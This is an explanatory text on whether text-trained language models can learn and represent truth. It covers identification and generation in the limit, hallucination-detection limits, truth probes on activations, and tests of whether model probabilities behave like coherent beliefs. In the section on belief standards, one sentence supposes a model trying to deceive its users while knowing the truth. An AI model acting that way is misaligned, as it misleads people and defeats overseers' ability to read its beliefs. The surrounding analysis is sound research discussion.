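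In 1967, Mark Gold introduced a way to study learning from unlimited data without assuming anything about probabilities. A "language" is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. A supplier picks one candidate as the true language and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, however unhelpful, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite number of examples, it names the right language and never changes its answer. To apply this to truth, we can treat each string as a statement and each language as the set of statements true in one possible world.

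Identification often fails even for simple lists of candidates. Suppose the strings are integers, and the candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer *a*, "*a* and everything above it". The supplier shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner answers "0 and everything above it", which it must do eventually because that answer may be correct. The supplier then shows −1 and continues upward from where it stopped until the learner answers "−1 and everything above it", then shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner keeps returning to wrong answers forever.

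Dana Angluin showed in 1980 when a learner can identify the right candidate on a list from true examples alone. Roughly, each candidate needs a finite set of examples that doesn't fit any smaller candidate contained in it. A list fails this test if it includes "all integers" and, for every integer *a*, "*a* and everything above it", because any finite set of integers also fits the candidate that starts at its smallest member.

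*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets an easier task. The learner only has to produce strings, not name the language, and after some finite number of examples every string it produces must be new and belong to the true language. In the whole-number example, the learner can simply add 1 to the largest number it has seen, which works for every candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm can succeed at this task for every list of infinite languages.

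Their algorithm considers one more candidate at each step and discards any candidate that lacks one of the examples seen so far. A remaining candidate is critical if it lies inside every remaining candidate before it in the list. The algorithm outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

For example, the candidate languages might be, in order, all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 5. The true language is the even numbers.

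| Step | New example | Last critical candidate | Output | Is it in the true language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | All positive whole numbers | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | Multiples of 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 4 | Even numbers | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | Multiples of 4 | 16 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | Even numbers | 6 | Yes |

At step 4 the algorithm picks the wrong language, but its output is still correct because every multiple of 4 is even. The general proof also relies on the chosen language lying inside the true one. Any candidate that comes before the true language and doesn't contain all of it will eventually lack one of the examples, and the algorithm will discard it. Once all such candidates are gone, every remaining candidate before the true language contains it, so the true language is critical. Any critical candidate later in the list lies inside the true language, so the last critical candidate is either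 the true language or a part of it.

This result is encouraging for getting truth from true text, but we can't use it to determine when to start trusting the output. The algorithm gets no feedback, and *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) points out that the step at which errors stop can depend on both the true language and the order of the examples. For a finite list of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a fixed number of distinct examples is always enough for errors to stop.

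### The cost of covering every truth

Because the algorithm is cautious, it leaves out part of the language. At step 4 it would output only multiples of 4, which are half of the even numbers, and with an infinite list the range can keep narrowing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator could avoid false strings and still cover the whole language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that a next-token generator usually can't avoid all false strings and also have breadth, which means being able to eventually produce every unseen string in the true language. It can't do both for any list of candidate languages from which a learner can't identify the true one in the limit.

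This is because a generator that did both would reveal the true language. One can check whether a next-token generator could produce a given string by going through it token by token. Someone could therefore compare each candidate language with what the generator can produce, and only the true language would keep matching. In the whole-number case, suppose the examples so far are 0, 1 and 2. If "all whole numbers" is true, a generator with breadth must be able to produce −1, but if "0 and everything above it" is true, −1 is an error.

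Log loss penalizes a model far more for ruling out a true string than for giving a false one a small probability, so training favors covering true strings over excluding false ones. This is why a base model guesses an answer to the birthday question instead of producing only what it has seen.

However, the theorem counts a generator as a failure if it could ever produce a single false string, no matter how unlikely. With unlimited text from a fixed source, the total probability a model gives to false strings can shrink toward zero without ever reaching it. So the LessWrong defender is roughly right about the average error rate on text from the source. But a model with a tiny average error rate can still be wrong about every rare question.

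Requiring slightly less than full breadth doesn't help much. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the problem remains even if the generator may miss a finite number of true strings, as long as its output must eventually settle. Other researchers measure breadth by density, roughly the share of the true language that a generator covers. For example, a generator that produces all the multiples of 4 covers half of the even numbers. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) is part of this work.

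### Why true examples can't expose false ones

If a generator can't avoid errors while covering everything, perhaps another program could detect them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied such a program in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector receives the true strings one by one and can check whether the model could produce any given string. It succeeds if, after a finite number of steps, it always correctly determines whether the model can produce anything false.

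They proved that a detector can do this exactly when a learner can identify the true language. A learner that knows the true language can compare the model's strings with it. Conversely, a learner that has a detector can run it on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. The examples eventually eliminate candidates that lack a true string, and the detector eliminates those that contain a false one. The first remaining candidate is then the true language.

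A detector trained only on true statements can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet. Labelled false examples solve this. If the detector is shown every string, labelled true or false, it only has to wait for a string labelled false that the model could produce. Kalavasis and colleagues found that false examples also let a generator have breadth without errors.

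Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited, because their result assumes a supplier who eventually labels every possible statement correctly, while human raters label only a tiny fraction and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it could still work if some labels were wrong.

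True text may also contain more information about falsehood than these theorems allow. The theorems treat strings as meaningless, so they ignore that one statement can deny another. A true text can contain the sentence "It is false that lightning never strikes the same place twice", which gives any reader who understands it a labelled false example. If every statement or its denial eventually appeared in the text, the true statements of one candidate world could never be a subset of another's, and a learner could identify the true world by eliminating candidates until one remained. Real text is far from this complete. Writers deny popular errors, but they don't list the 364 dates on which a stranger was not born.

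Real text also contains errors and, increasingly, text written by models. *GenLimitLib* (2026) describes a version of the game, introduced by Racca and colleagues, in which the supplier can mix the generator's own earlier outputs into the examples. It considers a demanding kind of generation in which the generator must choose a language from a fixed list, and after some point every language it chooses must lie inside the true one. For one list of only three languages, no deterministic generator can do this, even with unlimited memory, because it can't distinguish its own mistakes from true examples once those mistakes come back as examples.

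### True text and truthful answers

The LessWrong suggestion works if the true text consists of a truthful agent's replies to prompts and that agent has the same evidence as the model. P would then equal Q, so the log loss would be lowest at Q. (The later section on changing the text or the reward considers how developers might approach this.) Deleting false sentences from ordinary writing would produce quite different text.

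One difference is selection. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of drugs that don't work, and five show a benefit by chance. Journals publish those five and five of the other 95. Each report is accurate, but half report a benefit, so a predictor trained on them will predict a benefit in half of all trials, when the true figure is one in 20. Gold's framework avoids this by requiring every true string to appear eventually. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes that requirement by allowing the generator to be shown only part of the true language. It measures a generator's precision (how much of its output is true) and recall (how much of the truth it covers).

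A user may also ask something that no text has answered yet, such as whether a new compound is toxic. An endless supply of true text would eventually include the answer, but the user needs it now, and for undecidable questions no program could work out every answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their result to prompts, so that the generator must complete whatever text the supplier provides. But a true completion doesn't necessarily answer the question. The generator could complete "Is this compound toxic?" with "Chemists have not yet tested it."

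Finally, in these models, all truths are equally good and all errors are equally bad. A generator that answered a question about chest pain with true statements about even numbers would meet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's standard. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is. In a reply about chest pain, omitting the advice to call an ambulance matters much more than getting the year of a study wrong, even though the omission doesn't make any sentence false.

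## How a signal for truth can form inside a text predictor

Training a model only to predict text may teach it to track which sentences are true, even though the training doesn't favor true sentences over false ones. Suppose a story says that Anna left her keys in a drawer and that her brother moved them to a coat pocket while she was out. The model has to represent Anna's belief to predict where she says her keys are, and their actual location to predict what she finds when she opens the drawer. Many texts include people who turn out to be wrong, so representing the facts separately from what those people believe lowers the log loss.

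This argument concerns facts within a text, and what is true in a story may be false in the real world. The argument for general knowledge depends instead on how true and false statements are distributed among documents.

### False statements that occur together

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to say that the Earth is flat. A predictor that recognises the first claim as false can therefore give the second a higher probability.

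They looked for this pattern in a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. Among the roughly 71,000 mentions with a definite label, 2.09 percent were labelled false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high. So if one mention in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 percent.

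This evidence is weaker than it seems, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a planned strike did not take place therefore contains a "false" event. The figures show that denials cluster in news articles, but not that false claims do. The hypothesis is still plausible because some authors are more reliable than others, as in the earlier mixture of authors.

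Ravfogel and colleagues designed a task to work out how such clustering would help a predictor. Each text has four tokens, a subject and an attribute followed by another subject and attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Otherwise both are random, as in "France, Oslo, Japan, Lima". The model can predict the last token better if it checks whether the first pair is correct.

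Let A be the number of possible attributes, and suppose it is large. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair should give "Tokyo" a probability of about ρ and each other attribute about (1 − ρ)/A. Its average log loss on the last token is

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/A) = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln A

where H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy, meaning the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. A model that checks the first pair can almost always tell which kind of text it is reading. Its loss is zero on true texts and ln A on random ones, or (1 − ρ) ln A on average. The check therefore saves H(ρ).

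The saving is largest, about 0.69, when half the texts are true. It falls to 0.50 when 80 percent are true and to 0.056 when 99 percent are. These figures assume that the two pairs are always both correct or both random. In real documents, the first statement is weaker evidence about the second, so the saving is smaller.

### How one layer can detect a mismatch

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and its layers add further vectors to it. Ravfogel and colleagues studied a model with a single attention layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far. A normalisation step then rescales the result to a fixed length.

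During training, this layer developed a simple way to compare a subject with its attribute. "France" adds a component for Paris and subtracts one for France, while "Paris" does the reverse. After "France, Paris", these contributions cancel if they are the same size. After "France, Oslo", the components for Paris and Norway remain with a plus sign, and those for France and Oslo remain with a minus sign.

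The leftover components make the vector longer after a mismatch, and normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference that later calculations can use. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 1, and each of the four leftover components has length 1 and is at right angles to everything else. The total length is then 1 after a match and √5, or about 2.24, after a mismatch. Dividing by the total length leaves the rest of the vector at 1 after a match and shrinks it to 0.45 after a mismatch.

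A linear probe can detect this difference. It multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and compares the sum with a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without the normalisation step, no linear probe can separate true from false pairs at the attribute token in this model.

The same rescaling changes the model's next prediction. After "France, Paris, Japan", the component for Tokyo is relatively large, so the model gives Tokyo a high probability. After "France, Oslo, Japan", that component is smaller, so the probabilities are more even. This predicts well because the last attribute in a false text is random.

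### Facts first, then a signal

In a version where training could adjust the whole model, Ravfogel and colleagues used 512 subjects and made 99 percent of the texts true. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage, it gave the correct last attribute a probability close to 1 even when the first pair was false.

A linear probe could not separate true from false texts until about 7,500 batches into training, when the model had trained on around a million texts. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident after a false pair. This delay makes sense, because a network can't detect that "France" and "Oslo" don't match before it has learned what does match. The delay was longer when false texts were rarer. The signal still appeared when 99.9 percent of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

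Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. For this test, Ravfogel and colleagues took simple facts from the CounterFact dataset, made false versions by swapping the attributes, and joined true sentences with other true sentences and false sentences with other false ones.

They also tested models trained on ordinary text. One of these, Meta's Llama-3-8B, completed statements about the languages people speak. The correct word was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe on the model's middle and late layers separated true from false statements with more than 95 percent accuracy.

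Pythia-6.9B's developers released copies of the model from many stages of training, so researchers can use it to study how such a signal develops. The table gives some of Ravfogel and colleagues' measurements. The probe score is the chance that a linear probe ranks a randomly chosen true context above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra uncertainty after false context |
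|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The signal and the effect of false context both grew as the model learned more facts, but the phases overlapped, perhaps because web text keeps introducing new facts during training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The tests on pretrained models therefore support the idea that predictors respond to the truth of earlier statements, but not the mechanism in the one-layer model, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one possible route.

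### True or merely common?

In the four-token task, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. If 99 percent of the texts paired France with Oslo, the network would learn to treat "France, Paris" as the mismatch. If most authors repeat the proverb about lightning, a signal of this kind would mark it as true.

Clustering could in principle correct some popular errors. Suppose the minority who reject a false proverb are also more accurate about capitals, dates and boiling points. A predictor would then predict text better if it grouped rejecting the proverb with those facts, even though more people repeat the proverb. The experiments don't test this, because each subject has one dominant attribute and the false attributes are random. The same process would group a misconception with the facts if careful writers believed it.

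### When right and wrong answers are equally common

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) examined whether frequency decides what counts as true by training transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and incorrect answers were equally frequent.

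The usual way to test such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This comparison favors the correct solution even if the model gives right and wrong solutions the same total probability. Suppose a model gives "56" a probability of 0.5 as the answer to 7 × 8, and gives ten wrong answers 0.05 each. The model is as likely to answer wrongly as correctly, but "56" is still ten times as likely as any single wrong answer.

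Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total probability of the wrong solutions)

A model that reproduces the training frequencies has a share of exactly 50 percent, no matter how many wrong solutions are possible. A higher share means the model favors the correct solution.

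The errors were random in one set of corpora, while in another a single false rule produced the same kind of error in every problem of a given type. The table includes the usual comparison and the share. The last column compares correct and wrong solutions of the same length, because shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct solution beats one random error | Share against all random errors | Share against a consistent false rule |
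|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models favored correct solutions over random errors by nine percentage points. A model of that size had a similar figure, 59.4 percent, on a second corpus. Small models spread probability over wrong solutions they have never seen, so the low shares of the smaller models don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters had a share of only 64.1 percent after training on a corpus with no errors.

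When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, models of every size showed no clear preference between correct and false solutions, with one exception. When the false solutions outnumbered the correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90 percent. The exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. With that rule, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 55.6 percent of comparisons, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

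Perfect prediction would put the share at 50 percent, so the nine-point preference must come from how a network of limited size learns in limited time. Such a network gains more from learning a correct method for multiplying, which works on every problem, than from learning a random error, which doesn't help with the next one.

An earlier version of the preprint attributed the preference to compression. Correct solutions have a short description because a few rules generate them all, while random errors have to be stored one by one. If training favors short descriptions, it should favor the truth over random errors but not over a compact false rule. On this account, a false rule should lose more probability the longer its description is.

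Krestnikov's later tests did not support this claim. Increasing the number of false rules from one to two raised the correct solution's success in the usual comparison from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the probability stayed at about 48 percent. Success rose because the two wrong solutions split the false probability between them. Another experiment varied the number of constants the false rule had to store from 1 to 64. If the claim were true, the correct solution's share would have risen with the number of constants, but it fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

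Whether a model can predict the errors seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was between 54 and 57 percent when the errors were random, but between 43 and 45 percent when one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The models may have become less confident in the correct solution without coming to prefer the false system. In one of them, the correct solution still received 65 percent of the probability when Krestnikov compared it with only the error that the digit determined.

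These were small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. But if the result carries over, a predictor can discount scattered mistakes most easily. The errors in proverbs, propaganda and systems such as astrology would be harder to discount because they recur in a predictable form, like a consistent false rule.

### What sentence probabilities reveal about logic

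A predictor may also learn logical relations between sentences. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "It thundered and rained" entails "It rained", but not the reverse. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about the people who wrote the text, a perfect predictor's probabilities are enough to determine which sentences entail which others.

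Their simplest version assumes that authors choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let P(x, y) be the probability that an author writes x and then y. The theorem is that x entails y exactly when

P(x, y) = P(x, x)

An author who believes x and y are both true is as likely to follow x with y as to repeat x. An author who believes x is true and y is false may repeat x but will never add y. So P(x, x) exceeds P(x, y) whenever x can be true while y is false. The two are equal only when this is impossible, which is what it means for x to entail y.

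Suppose that dry days, rainy days without thunder and rainy days with thunder are equally common, and that an author describes each day with two true sentences chosen from "It was dry", "It rained" and "It thundered". On a day with thunder, "It rained" and "It thundered" are both true, so there are four possible ordered pairs, including repeats, each with a probability of 1/4. On other days, only one sentence is true, so the author writes it twice.

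| Two sentences | Probability |
|---|---|
| It thundered. It thundered. | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| It thundered. It rained. | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| It rained. It rained. | 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12 |
| It rained. It thundered. | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |

The first two probabilities are equal, so thunder entails rain in this small world. The last two differ, so rain doesn't entail thunder. Someone could work this out from the probabilities without knowing what the sentences mean.

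Real authors don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also considered authors who try to be informative without wasting effort, a picture of conversation that comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. For these authors, x entails y exactly when

P(x, y) / P(x, end) = P(y, y) / P(y, end)

Each side is a ratio that compares adding y with stopping. On the right, the author has just said y, so repeating it takes effort and adds no information. If x entails y, adding y after x is equally pointless, so the two ratios are equal.

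The theorem applies to a perfect predictor, and estimating these probabilities from text takes an enormous amount of data. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences when the sentences being tested have four words, and about 10¹⁷ when they have ten. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 10¹⁰ sentences. A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but its training data contains few examples from which to learn P(y, y), because people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row.

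Nevertheless, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later found some of the predicted information in real models. It applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The score distinguished entailment from other relations well above chance, and generally did so better in models that predicted text better.

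However, the test worked in the opposite direction from the theory. Authors who avoid redundancy should rarely write a sentence that the previous one entails, but the models gave such sentences higher probabilities than others. (Sentence pairs that turned on "and" or "or" were an exception, and fitted the original theory better.)

The likely reason is that people often write redundant sentences. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences were implied by the five sentences before them. The researchers roughly estimated that an author who avoided redundancy would write such a sentence less than once in 20,000. Many of the redundant sentences in the samples repeated a point for emphasis, and others gave a summary or conclusion, as when a reviewer lists everything wrong with a meal and then writes that it was disappointing. The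 researchers couldn't rule out that errors in the models' probabilities caused the reversal.

The reversal is consistent with the general idea that text contains information about logic, but it undermines the claim that we can derive how to read that information from a simple theory of authors. The researchers discovered which way the score pointed by comparing it with human labels. The 2024 paper also notes a correction to the original theorem, which is that the test can mistake a pair of sentences that almost contradict each other for an entailment.

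Even a perfect test of entailment wouldn't identify which sentences are true. A "truthful" author in the 2022 proof only has to believe what they write. If everyone believed the false claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice, a perfect predictor's probabilities would still show that this claim entails "Lightning has never struck this tree twice".

### Reading truth from activations

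Researchers can also look for a truth signal in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2023) looked for one using pairs of contrasting statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2024) subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is a direction, and a probe can classify a new statement as true or false by how far its activations lie along it.

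A probe could score highly on such a test by detecting a property other than truth that differs between the true and false examples, such as how often a statement appears on the web. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who have examined whether these probes measure beliefs, argue that a probe should also give values we can interpret as uncertainty. Most probes give only a statement's distance from the line between true and false. A small distance could mean that the model has no firm belief about the statement, or that the probe measures the model's belief poorly.

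*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) disputes three assumptions behind most probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, which leaves no place for statements the model has no information about. The second is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no reason to represent the statement as false. The third is that the signal is at the final token, often a full stop. It may instead be strongest at the word that makes the statement true or false.

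The test of these assumptions used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as the city of "Staakess" in "Marbate". The test covered 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The common probes did moderately well on the topic they were trained on and worse on the other two. They often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. In some settings, they were less accurate than asking the model. A new probe that used every token and had a third category, "neither", was more accurate and transferred better between topics. The directions it found for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, which suggests that the models don't represent a false statement simply as one that lacks truth.

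The third category is harder to interpret. A probe could detect that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar name without detecting whether the model has evidence about the statement. A model might have learned every word in "Anna had soup on Tuesday" and still have no information about whether the sentence is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a substitute for real gaps in what a model has learned. They also tested only simple English statements that relate two things.

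These tests don't separate truth from what people usually write, either. The true statements came from a geographical database, a medical database and a dictionary, and most authors agree with reference works on such topics. To tell the two apart, a test needs statements on which popular opinion is wrong, such as the proverb about lightning. It should also include popular beliefs that are true, because otherwise a probe could pass by rejecting whatever is popular.

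### From a signal to an answer

A probe can accurately detect a signal that the model doesn't use. One way to check whether the model uses it is to change the activations and see how the output changes. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3-8B's average activations for true and false statements and added it to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading sentences.

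Such a change could also make many other words more likely, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared its effect on the correct answer with its effect on a random answer of the same length. Moving the activations along their own probe's direction for truth affected the correct answer more, with an average standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the direction found by subtracting averages. Another direction had an effect of 0.41 but was much less reliable for classifying statements on new topics. Researchers therefore have to measure separately how well a signal identifies true statements and how strongly it influences the output.

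A signal that influences the output may make it less truthful. In the four-token task, the network detects that "France, Oslo" is false and gives "Tokyo" a lower probability. Llama-3-8B likewise became less likely to complete a statement correctly after false ones. A good predictor should behave this way if false statements occur together, but a truthful agent who noticed an error would still answer the next question correctly.

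Training on prediction alone does not reward a network for using the signal to correct popular errors, such as the proverb about lightning. Making the model give the true answer more often requires changing how it uses the signal, either by adjusting its activations, as in these experiments, or by training it further.

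## Whether the model's probabilities behave like beliefs

A thermostat's behavior is controlled by an accurate signal about temperature, yet few people would say it believes the room is cold. So finding a signal for truth that affects a language model's answers doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs. We also need to know whether its probabilities are consistent with each other, whether they change correctly with new evidence, and whether they stay the same when the tone or character changes.

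### Four conditions for a belief

To find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let them choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that this doesn't work for a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs there. They propose four conditions for belief, which an internal state can meet to varying degrees.

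| Condition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is right about settled facts that the model should know | Other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on those facts |
| Coherence | The state obeys logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it | Many states that aren't beliefs are coherent too |
| Uniformity | One method can read the state on every subject | The signal may differ even between plain and negated statements about cities |
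| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Nobody knows how the model combines it with everything else |

They require accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on bad evidence may be reasonable and wrong, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. A model that has learned the proverb about lightning could still meet their condition, because it only has to be accurate on settled facts that it should know.

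Even on those facts, a probe can detect a property other than truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes by Azaria and Mitchell that had scored over 80 percent on common facts in a test without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

Coherence is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that properties other than truth would also pass such tests, including "believed by most Westerners". That property would fail some of them, because a majority can believe each of two claims without a majority believing both (the discursive dilemma). But the shares of people who believe each claim are coherent if each person's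 beliefs are, so a predictor of P could pass every test of coherence while representing only how popular each claim is.

Researchers test whether a model uses the state by changing it, as in the experiments in the previous section. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If shifting its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. The test is harder to interpret if we don't know what the model is trying to do, because a model that is trying to deceive us also needs to know what is true.

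The truth probes in the previous section only partly meet these conditions. They are accurate on simple facts, and changing the signal changes the answer, but many work poorly on new topics.

### Odds that don't add up

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-token predictor can't give coherent odds, however large it is. Suppose only one of several candidates, including Red and Blue, can win an election. A model gives a probability to each of three forecasts. The table uses Goldstein's numbers.

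| Forecast | Model's probability for it | Red wins | Blue wins | Red or Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Someone asks the model for the three probabilities in separate conversations, at temperature zero. The most likely answers about Red and about Blue come from forecast 1, so the model gives those. For the chance that Red or Blue wins, the model answers 30 percent, because forecasts 2 and 3 both give that number and have a combined probability of 0.6. The model's three answers are therefore incoherent, even though each forecast is coherent.

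A gambler could exploit this with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The model would pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if Red wins, pay $40 for the same bet on Blue, and sell the same bet on "Red or Blue" for $30. It is then $40 down. If either candidate wins, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another, so it still loses $40.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives the preference order A-B-C a probability of 0.4, and the orders B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A a probability of 0.2 each. Then it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with its original option and less money.

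Goldstein's explanation is that choosing the most likely sentence about a probability is a different task from working out the probability. Someone unsure which forecast to trust would average the forecasts, and the averages in the last row are coherent.

### Whether the argument reaches a truthful agent

The contradiction can disappear within a single conversation, where the model's input includes its previous answers, as with the three authors earlier. Goldstein accepts this and suggests that each conversation might have its own agent, with beliefs that the next conversation's agent doesn't share. Such an agent would resemble a person with unsettled preferences who makes a choice and then sticks to it.

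We can also recover the coherent odds from separate conversations. If we ask about Red many times at temperature 1, the model answers 30 percent in four conversations out of ten, 20 percent in three and 10 percent in three, for an average of 21 percent. Averaging the same way gives 25 percent for Blue and 46 percent for Red or Blue, which is the sum of the two. The token probabilities therefore contain coherent odds that a single reply doesn't show.

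A truthful agent would average the forecasts before answering. If asked about Red, it would say "21%" every time, so its next-token probabilities for that answer would be close to 1, even though it is very unsure who will win. A predictor that matched this Q would give coherent odds across separate conversations.

Goldstein considers this solution and argues that training prevents it. Text about likelihoods is as varied as other text, so a good predictor will spread its probability over several answers, and techniques that prevent overfitting discourage extreme probabilities. The point about varied text is a sound objection to training on P, but it doesn't apply to Q, where the answer doesn't vary. The point about extreme probabilities is weaker, because a predictor can still be nearly certain of the next word when the text leaves little doubt, as after "The capital of France is". The argument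 therefore shows that a predictor of ordinary text will tend to give incoherent odds, but not that the next-token format requires them.

Goldstein also argues that the internal signals found by probes can't be beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to cause actions. An agent works out how good each action would be, while a predictor selects its output by probability alone. This seems right for a base model but less convincing for a model after reward training. The ideal result of that training multiplies each token's earlier probability by a measure of how well its continuations score, so the new probabilities partly reflect the value of what follows.

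### Revising beliefs through further training

Even if a model starts out incoherent, it may be able to repair its beliefs and revise them sensibly. Betz and Richardson (2023) tested this in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, using their earlier study's artificial ranking language, whose sentences each compare two items. They trained 60 small networks on texts by simulated authors, then on texts the networks generated themselves, and then introduced a new sentence that contradicted something all the simulated authors had agreed on.

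After the initial training, the networks gave a sentence and its denial probabilities that added up to 1, as they should. But their probabilities often broke the multiplication rule, which says that the probability of "p and q" is the probability of p times the probability of q given p. Training the networks on their own texts greatly reduced these violations.

The new sentence allowed a test of conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for revising beliefs. Under this rule, the new probability of each claim should equal its old probability given the evidence. For example, suppose you think a match has a 40 percent chance of going ahead, and a 90 percent chance if the rain stops. If you then learn only that the rain has stopped, your probability should rise to 90 percent.

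The networks generated their own training texts, and Betz and Richardson put the new sentence in a fifth of the prompts. The networks came to accept the sentence fully, and their other probabilities moved toward the values that conditionalization requires. However, their conditional probabilities changed too, although learning that the rain has stopped, for example, shouldn't change how much you think rain matters. The same network also sometimes reacted very differently to similar pieces of evidence. Betz and Richardson conclude that the networks are "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

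The networks revised their beliefs well only when they could write out the consequences. Training on the new sentence alone made their probabilities incoherent. Training on it together with a record of their old beliefs pushed their probabilities toward 50 percent, and they violated the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C more than four times as often. In this study, ordinary prediction training didn't update the networks' other beliefs to fit the new information.

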